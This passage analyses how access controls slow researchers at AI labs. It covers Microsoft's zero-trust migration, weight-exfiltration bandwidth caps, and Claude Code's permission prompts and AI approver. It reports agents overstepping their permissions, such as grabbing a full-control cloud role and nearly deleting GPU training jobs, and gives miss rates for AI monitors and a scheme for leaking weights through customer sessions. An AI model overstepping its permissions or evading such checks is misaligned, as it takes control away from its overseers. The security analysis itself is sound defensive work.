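A similar project at Microsoft came closer to harming developers' productivity. Microsoft wanted to stop trusting its own network, which had more than a million devices and served over 200,000 employees and partners. It planned to deploy the new design on all its wired and wireless networks worldwide, but "soon learned how disruptive that would be to our developers and infrastructure", according to programme manager Mildred Jammer.

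Microsoft changed its wireless networks first and its wired ones later, starting each time with small groups that resembled the larger population. The pandemic made the work easier because engineers could change the networks in nearly empty buildings.

Microsoft's *Lessons learned in engineering Zero Trust networking* says that deployment wasn't typically disruptive, but that many of the company's developers' systems had been built for the old network and adapted poorly. Microsoft introduced its new wireless network on one floor of an occupied building, then in whole buildings, and eventually in several buildings a day. Before requiring a new login check, it could run the check silently and warn the owners of devices that would fail.

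Microsoft also had thousands of air-handling units, and changing the network address of each one meant visiting the building and plugging in a laptop. At 30 minutes each, 3,000 units would take 1,500 hours. Microsoft put such devices on an isolated part of the network instead of trying to make them meet the new rules. A lab may similarly find that isolating an old machine is less work than rewriting the software that runs on it.

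Microsoft changed its zero-trust migration plan partly because the migration threatened to disrupt developers' work. Its account gives no figures for delayed projects or failed programs, so it does not show how much work developers lost.

The new rules also caused mistrust. Carmichael Patton, a senior security architect at Microsoft, called least privilege "a little bit of a struggle" because the company had generally given people broad access, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft details zero-trust transition, challenges* (2022). Even some members of the security organisation wondered whether Microsoft still wanted them to have access to company applications. When Patton's team asked what zero trust meant to them, their answers included "untrusted" and "I don't believe you".

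Patton also said that "almost nothing happened" when Microsoft sent its staff home during the pandemic, because it had already moved most of its work to the cloud. This suggests that employees could keep working under the new system, but the remark concerns remote access and does not measure output. It also offers little evidence about developers whose older tools depended on the office network.

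### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft has since applied zero-trust principles much more widely through its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve the security of its logins, networks, code and cloud services. Its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

That is about 31,000 years of work, which would cost $6.2 billion at an assumed $200,000 a year. Much of the work was repairs and monitoring rather than access restrictions, so only part of that sum is the cost of least privilege. The figure also leaves out the time that engineers not doing security work lost to the new controls.

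The programme is still far from finished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. If the total is still 28, as it was in November 2025, another ten are further behind.

Microsoft's summary, *Securing our future* (2026), gives many figures for security coverage but none for engineers' time. The table combines some of these coverage figures with one from April 2025. The last column is an estimate of how each measure could affect daily work.

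| Measure | Progress | Likely effect on engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Login methods that resist phishing | 99.97% of user and device pairs, July 2026 | Little, once people have the right device |
| A check that a person is present when code changes | 81% of production code branches, April 2025 | A short interruption |
| Blocking unapproved sources of software packages | 83% of build pipelines, July 2026 | A delay when someone needs a package that isn't available internally |
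| Removing unused applications | 1.4 million removed, July 2026 | Little, unless someone still needed one |

The presence check, a fresh login when merging code, affects many engineers but takes each of them very little time. Microsoft's *Zero Trust source code access*, a guide for other companies, describes protections for more than 100,000 engineers "with minimal disruption", but warns that the check adds time and may feel inconvenient. If 100,000 engineers each merged five changes a week and every check took 15 seconds, the checks would take about 2,100 hours a week, equal to the work of 52 full-time staff but only 0.05% of the engineers' time.

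Other measures take more work to introduce. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative adoption* warns that dividing a network can break connections between older systems, that modernising build pipelines takes a lot of work at the start, and that administration is likely to become more complex at first. These warnings are written for customers and don't measure what happened inside Microsoft, but they are consistent with the company's earlier trouble with developers' systems.

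The closest thing to published evidence on engineers' experience is a survey result in Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025), which says that engineers' sentiment about security had risen by nine points since February 2024. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* treats sentiment as an early sign of whether people will keep using controls or bypass them.

This is worth measuring because workarounds often don't appear in access logs, but the published result is hard to interpret. Microsoft doesn't give the scale or the starting score with it. Engineers may also think security is more important and still find that it slows them down. By April 2025, the company had tied security to every employee's performance review, which could have made people more careful about criticising it.

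### From network access to model weights

BeyondCorp mostly changed how people reached their applications. Engineers lost their direct connections to servers, but they could still open the same bug tracker and see the same data. By contrast, a lab that restricts access to its model weights may take away an ability that people use, which is to read the weight file or run any program on it.

The difference hardly matters for some jobs. If an evaluator has a query interface that works well before the lab removes her old access, her move should resemble that of Google employees who used web applications. An interpretability researcher is more like the employees who used design software, because she may need something that the standard replacement can't do.

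These harder cases can account for most of the loss. Suppose that 300 of the illustrative lab's 500 researchers lose nothing when it restricts the weights, 150 lose 2% of their time and 50 lose 20%. The average loss is 2.6%, but the 50 researchers account for 77% of the total. They might file only a few support requests, since the help desk can't give them an interface that doesn't exist yet. A lab should therefore measure their work separately instead of relying on a company-wide average like Google's.

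A log of who opens the weights would also be less informative for the lab than the simulator was for Google. Google needed to know whether a connection would work under the new rules. A lab also has to know whether a researcher could have got the same result without reading the file. Somebody who understands the experiment has to judge that, because the log doesn't record what she was trying to find out. Research code also changes quickly, so a program that passes the test this week may need different access next week.

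Rare needs are also easy to miss. To remove unneeded VPN access, Google warned employees who went 45 days without using the VPN for a service that BeyondCorp didn't support, and removed their access after another 30 days unless they used such a service. Under the same rule, a researcher who needs direct access to a checkpoint at random times, on average once every six months, has about a 66% chance of going 75 days from any given date without using it, and so losing it. That may be acceptable if she can get it back quickly, but not if the delay holds up work on a failed training run.

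BeyondCorp also addressed a narrower threat, an outsider who gets onto the office network. An employee can still misuse the applications she is allowed to open. Linwei Ding, for example, had permission to see the files he stole, so checking his identity and his laptop on every request would not have stopped him.

Google could prepare slowly because its employees kept working on the old network. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI instead stopped many workloads before moving them. Google's approach interrupts less work, but it leaves the old access open for longer.

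Suppose the illustrative lab faces a 3% yearly chance of a theft that would cost it $1 billion, and a migration would remove all of that risk. Taking six months instead of one would add about $12.5 million of expected losses. That equals 5% of the researchers' yearly pay, so the faster migration would be worth it if it took up less than about 2.6 extra weeks of each researcher's time. The lab could also restrict the most valuable weights immediately and move everything else gradually.

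A lab might get a productivity gain like the one Google claimed if its present controls are as inconvenient as the old VPN. Suppose half of the illustrative lab's 400 weekly manual requests are for access to weights, and a restricted interface lets researchers do the same work without asking. They would save 350 hours a week. Where researchers can already open the weights freely, there are no such waits to remove, so even a well-run migration will probably slow them down somewhat.

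## Ways to make access controls cheaper

A lab can reduce the time its researchers lose to access controls without giving everyone broad access again. The loss depends on how many requests researchers make, how many of those need a person's approval, how long they wait for an answer, and how much of that wait blocks their work. Each method below reduces a different one of these factors, and some avoid requests altogether.

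### Removing permissions nobody uses

A lab can compare the permissions each person holds with a log of the ones they have used. Software flags any unused for, say, 90 days and gives the person and the owner of each resource a week to object. It then removes the flagged permissions that drew no objection.

This reduces what a thief could reach with a stolen account and causes almost no approval waits, though it doesn't make anyone's work faster. It also makes access reviews shorter and more accurate. The bank employees who gave up permissions they turned out to need had relied on memory and vague descriptions. A log would have shown that they clicked the green button every day.

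Software can also look for people whose permissions differ from their colleagues'. Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg describe such a system in *Baaz*. It monitors changes to permissions on shared resources such as file servers, alerts administrators to likely mistakes and recommends corrections. It looks for people with too little access as well as people with too much. If nine of the ten people on a team can open a dataset, the tenth may lack access by mistake, and the administrator can grant it before that person has to ask.

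Figures for the share of unused permissions can be misleading, especially when they come from companies that sell clean-up tools. If a broad cloud role allows 1,000 actions and an engineer uses 20 of them, 98% of her permissions are unused, but most of those may be harmless. A more useful figure for a lab is the number of people who can open its most sensitive files but haven't done so in months.

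The main risk is removing a permission that someone needs rarely but urgently. If the illustrative lab removed 10,000 unused permissions and people needed 2% of them back within a year, the 200 requests would take 350 hours at 1.75 hours each. That is half of what the lab now loses in a week. But if some of the 200 were permissions to repair a training run, the idle chips could cost far more than the researchers' time, so the lab should exclude emergency permissions from the clean-up.

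Removing access can also backfire if an administrator responds to a complaint by granting broader access, as Xu and colleagues found administrators often do. If a lab records each removal, it can restore exactly what it took away.

### Predicting what people will need

Much of the delay comes from people finding out that they lack a permission only when they try to use it. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2008), in *Detecting and resolving policy misconfigurations in Access-control systems*, tried to predict these cases from the history of who had opened what. They used association rule mining, a method that online shops also use to find products that people buy together. It measures how reliable a pattern is:

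**confidence = people who opened A, B and C ÷ people who opened A and B**

For example, if 20 researchers have opened a project's training logs and configuration files, and 18 of them have also opened its test results, the confidence is 90%. The software can suggest that the other two will probably need the test results too. An administrator still has to approve the access, so the method also identifies which administrator to ask. OpenAI's AccessManager suggests a role once someone has decided to request access, while this method suggests access before she knows she needs it.

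On data from a working system that controlled office doors, the method reduced the number of delayed accesses by 43%. It correctly predicted 58% of the permissions people intended to grant, and users didn't spend more time on the system overall.

If a lab got the same result, its researchers would avoid 172 of their 400 manual requests a week and save about 300 hours. The approvers' work wouldn't fall, because they would still decide each case, and it could rise. If three in ten suggestions were wrong, the software would have to make 246 suggestions to get 172 right, and reviewing the other 74 would add about 12 hours a week to the approvers' work.

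If an approver accepted the wrong suggestions too, more than 3,800 unnecessary permissions would accumulate each year, unless they expired. If most of a team has access it shouldn't have, the software will also recommend that access for newcomers.

A lab would probably save less than 43%, because people go through the same doors every day, while a researcher starting something new may need a combination of data nobody has used before. The method suits routine needs, such as setting up a new team member, but not model weights, where a wrong prediction could do too much harm.

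### Testing a rule before enforcing it

A new access rule often blocks work that its designers didn't know about. To find that work in advance, a security team can run the rule in logging mode, where software records the actions the rule would have blocked but lets them through. The team then sorts the records by cause, changes the rule or the programs, and starts enforcing the rule when few legitimate actions would fail. Google did this for its network with BeyondCorp's simulator, and the same method works for file permissions or outbound allowlists.

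Logging mode reduces the number of requests and reveals problems faster than enforcement would. If a training program needs five websites that a new allowlist doesn't include, an enforced rule may stop it at the first one. The researcher gets that site approved, restarts the program and is blocked at the second. At 1.75 hours per request, she loses almost nine hours over the five sites. In logging mode the program keeps running, so all five sites appear in the log after one run, and the lab can deal with them before she loses any time.

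Testing a rule on logged actions can show how often it would block harmless ones, without interrupting anyone's work. Anthropic did this while developing an automatic check that decides whether Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, may carry out an action such as running a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The check's fast first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. Adding a second stage, which considered the flagged actions more carefully, reduced the share to 0.4%.

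A lab also has to decide how long to test. If a program runs n times without breaking the new rule, a common statistical approximation gives an upper limit on the probability p that any one run will break it:

**p ≈ 3/n**

If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in n runs. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate is probably below 1%. But the formula assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which is often untrue of research code. For example, a two-week test can miss a job that runs once a month.

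The old access stays open during the test, so a longer test leaves the lab exposed for longer. If the security team adds every destination in the log to the allowlist without asking what each one is for, it could also approve a destination used by a thief who is already inside.

### Limiting what leaves instead of who enters

Some controls don't change researchers' permissions. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a cap on outbound bandwidth, which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights. Researchers who stay within the limit don't have to request approval or wait for it.

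The method works because model weights are so large. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that models can have trillions of parameters, which take up terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB, so a thief who can send out 10 GB a day unnoticed would need 200 days to copy it. A researcher's daily charts and test scores might total only a few megabytes, so a limit that makes theft very slow can leave most people's work unaffected.

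Customer-facing services are harder to cap because they send out text all day. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that even these might send out no more data than a small multiple of the size of the weights. Developers who follow a well-known rule for efficient use of computing power train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers used the model to produce vastly more text than it was trained on, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. A lab's best model may therefore not produce many more tokens than it has parameters.

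A lab could also compress the text. It would keep a weaker model, which it can afford to lose, both inside and outside the protected area. The stronger model's answer then has to cross the boundary only as corrections to what the weaker one would have predicted. For a model with a trillion parameters that produces 20 trillion tokens, the totals are:

| Data sent per token | Total text sent | Compared with 2 TB of weights |
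|---|---:|---:|
| 16 bits, without compression | 40 TB | 20 times as much |
| 0.1 bits, Greenblatt's optimistic case | 0.25 TB | One-eighth as much |

In the second case, a lab could serve all its customers for the model's whole lifetime without letting out enough data to contain the weights. In 2024, Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such a scheme could fairly cheaply prevent theft by anyone who didn't get past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He isn't a security expert, and his biggest uncertainty was the ratio of output to parameters, since only the labs know how much text their models produce.

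Upload limits could fail to protect the weights of a model with many users. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined a thief who hides 128 bytes of the weights in every customer session. Stealing a 0.64 TB model this way would take about 500 months at ten million sessions a month, but only five months at a billion. The person who replied acknowledged that upload limits make sense only if the model's normal output is similar in size to its weights.

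The problem is easier inside a lab. Greenblatt suggests giving researchers servers next to the ones that hold the weights, with a generous limit on data moving between the two and a strict limit on data leaving the site. Researchers could then move large files within the site, and only the final results would count towards the strict limit.

Anthropic announced its cap in May 2025 and called it "preliminary". It expected to lower the cap until it was very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being detected. It also found that it had to map how data left its systems to set the cap, which made it better at detecting attacks. Anthropic didn't publish the cap's size or say how often legitimate work had run into it, so no measurement supports the claim that researchers hardly notice such caps.

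The cap on file transfers doesn't protect compact secrets, because any limit that lets a researcher send an ordinary email also lets them send a page of notes on a new training method. The measures RAND lists for protecting these secrets include limits on remote work, travel and communication, which restrict people much more than the cap does.

A secure room or a locked-down laptop also limits what people can take out rather than what they can see. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed both for outside auditors after a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, reportedly through a business partner. The laptop has no USB port or printer connection and does little except connect to the lab's research systems, so data can leave only through the screen.

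The leaked model had about 70 billion parameters, or 140 GB at two bytes each. If a screen shows 5 KB at a time, a thief who photographed one screen a second would need almost 11 months without a break to copy it. But a single photograph could capture a training method. Volkov and colleagues also left open whether working in a secure room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten, and the cost of using the room depends heavily on the answer.

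### When people approve everything

Automatic approval reduces the share of requests that a person has to review. The best published data comes from coding agents, which need permission for many small actions every day. Claude Code originally let its agent read files freely but required the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) acknowledged that constantly clicking "approve" slows people down and causes "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying attention to what they approve.

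Users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But people can become careless when dangerous prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything will be right 99.99% of the time and may go months without seeing a reason to read more closely.

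Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose own data is at risk. But that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, since they had as little to lose at the start as at the end. A lab that asks its approvers to decide hundreds of similar requests should expect the same decline. The approvals would still take up the approvers' time but would protect very little.

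Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

### Sandboxes and AI approvers

Anthropic first reduced the number of permission prompts with a sandbox. The agent can change files in its working folder but can't reach the network by default, and the user has to decide only when the agent needs something outside those limits. This cut prompts by 84%, so someone who used to see 100 a day would see 16 and could give each one more attention.

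An 84% cut in the illustrative lab's manual requests would reduce them from 400 to 64 a week, and the loss from 700 hours to 112. The 84% figure is good evidence that fixed boundaries can replace a lot of small decisions, but much weaker evidence about requests between teams. A prompt from a coding agent usually takes seconds to answer, and the user has the authority to answer it herself. With a sandbox, someone still has to decide whether a researcher should see another team's data.

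Anthropic then let a second AI model make most of the remaining decisions, in what it calls auto mode. This model receives the user's request and the agent's next action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. When the second model refuses an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, the user decides.

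This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. The results of the other tests vary:

| Test of the AI check | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | Missed 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted (March 2026 version) | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out (March 2026 version) | Missed 5.7% |
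| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | Missed 12% before improvements and 7% after |

The 52 real cases are a small sample, but they are closest to what goes wrong in practice. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An AI approver in a lab could make the same mistake, for example by treating a manager's approval of one experiment as permission for a similar one.

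In one case at Anthropic, an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and the check stopped it. Human administrators also make this mistake, and here the check enforced least privilege automatically. In another case, the check stopped an agent that was about to delete training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

The evidence that automatic approval increases output is weaker. Among business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). But they chose auto mode themselves, and those who rely most on agents may have been more productive and more likely to switch. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic has a reason to present the product favourably because it sells it.

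Even a low miss rate may not be enough against a thief, who can keep trying. If the check misses 7% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who makes five attempts has about a 30% chance of getting through at least once. Whether a person investigates the first refusal therefore matters more to a lab than whether the check stops a given attempt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

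### Can AI make strict permissions cheap?

Some AI safety researchers argue on the forum LessWrong that capable AI could make strict security much easier for labs. A security engineer rarely has time to write 100 lines of precise permissions for one script, run it, find out what she forgot and try again. An AI system could do this in minutes. It could also check every command a researcher enters. A researcher who enters 200 commands a day would wait less than seven minutes in total if each automatic check took two seconds, compared with 50 minutes if a human inspector took 15 seconds over each command.

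AI could also replace some permissions. An engineer would describe what she wants and an agent would run the commands on the cluster, so she would no longer need direct access. A dishonest engineer would find it harder to hide a harmful step in a plain description than in a long command.

A commenter on the forum argues that restricting access well involves harder work than writing the rules. A company has to work out how people could do their jobs with fewer permissions, and then persuade them to work that way. AI can't quickly change a team's habits. People dislike extra steps, particularly if they don't see the risk, and lab employees can threaten to leave for a competitor.

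Experience with Claude Code supports the first argument in cases where the old control was a nuisance. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were leading its engineers to turn off the checks, and the engineers needed little persuasion to accept something both safer and faster. Unlike those engineers, an interpretability researcher who can no longer run her own code on the weights has to give up a way of working, and a faster approval system won't help her if the approved tools can't do what she needs.

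AI will therefore probably shorten approval waits and reduce the work of writing rules before it makes losing access altogether less of a burden. An agent that does the restricted task well could change this, because researchers would have their own reason to use it.

An AI approver also creates a new target. If a single model approves every request, a trick that deceives it once may work everywhere, whereas an attacker who deceives one of 50 human approvers still has to deceive the others. A lab could let the model handle ordinary requests and keep human approval for copying weights or changing the approval system itself, since those requests should be rare enough for people to read properly.

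### Doing the slow work early

A lab can also make a future restriction less disruptive by preparing for it before it becomes urgent. In the short post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, Yonatan Cale proposes that heads of security at AI labs start preparing for isolated networks now and delay only the step that hurts productivity.

Some of the work takes a long time, such as installing extra network cables that nobody uses yet. Other work helps a lab learn what a restriction would break. With its employees' agreement, a lab could log which websites they use, then look for a replacement for each. For example, it could download a copy of Wikipedia, or give some employees a separate computer for social media and see whether they like it.

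Cale's most useful suggestion is to have engineers try a safer way to use the weights before the threat is urgent. The security team gives them a first version, and when they complain that it is too slow, they go back to their old access while the team improves it. If the lab waits, it has to force everyone to use whatever it can build quickly.

For example, a restricted interface might need four versions, each taking six weeks, before it suits the 50 researchers who depend most on the weights. If the lab has already removed their old access and they lose 20% of their time for those 24 weeks, the lab loses 240 weeks of work, or about $2.3 million at $500,000 per researcher per year. If ten volunteers instead test each version for a week and lose 20% of that time, the lab loses eight weeks of work, or less than $80,000.

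The preparation may turn out to be unnecessary. If it costs $400,000 in extra engineering time and would save $2.2 million, it is worth doing only if the chance of needing the restriction is above 18%. It also gives little protection until the final step, which managers can keep postponing because it is the most disruptive part. A lab could make postponement less likely by deciding in advance which event or model capability will trigger the restriction.

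Anthropic has done something similar. By October 2026, it had looked into which systems would take longest to change before it could work on an isolated network, listed the controls it would need, and begun to introduce them. But in May it had moved the deadline for the first phase from mid-May to the end of September, because it wanted the same people to improve its security more generally. Early preparation and urgent repairs need the same few security engineers, which is why Cale suggests delegating the preparation and spending money to save the engineers' time.

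The case for starting early is strongest for work that money can't speed up. RAND warns that some measures for protecting research secrets might need years of preparation and government support. But Cale's proposal rests on simple examples, and no lab has published a comparison of early and late preparation.

The table compares the methods by the cost they reduce and the evidence that they reduce it.

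| Method | Cost it reduces | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unused permissions | Time spent on access reviews; the risk from over-access | Good that unused access builds up, weak on time saved |
| Predicting needed access | The part of the approval wait that blocks work | Moderate: a measured 43% reduction, but for office doors |
| Testing rules in logging mode | Requests and failed runs after a new rule starts | Moderate: Google and Anthropic both used it, without measuring the time saved |
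| Capping outbound bandwidth | Requests, since permissions stay as they are | Strong reasoning for large files, no published data on staff time |
| Sandboxes for agents | The number of approvals | Good for coding agents (84% fewer prompts), weak for requests between teams |
| AI approval | The share of requests that need a person, and the wait | Good that it catches more than tired users do, weak on output |
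| Preparing early | Lost work when a restriction takes effect | Weak: plausible examples and one lab's partial experience |
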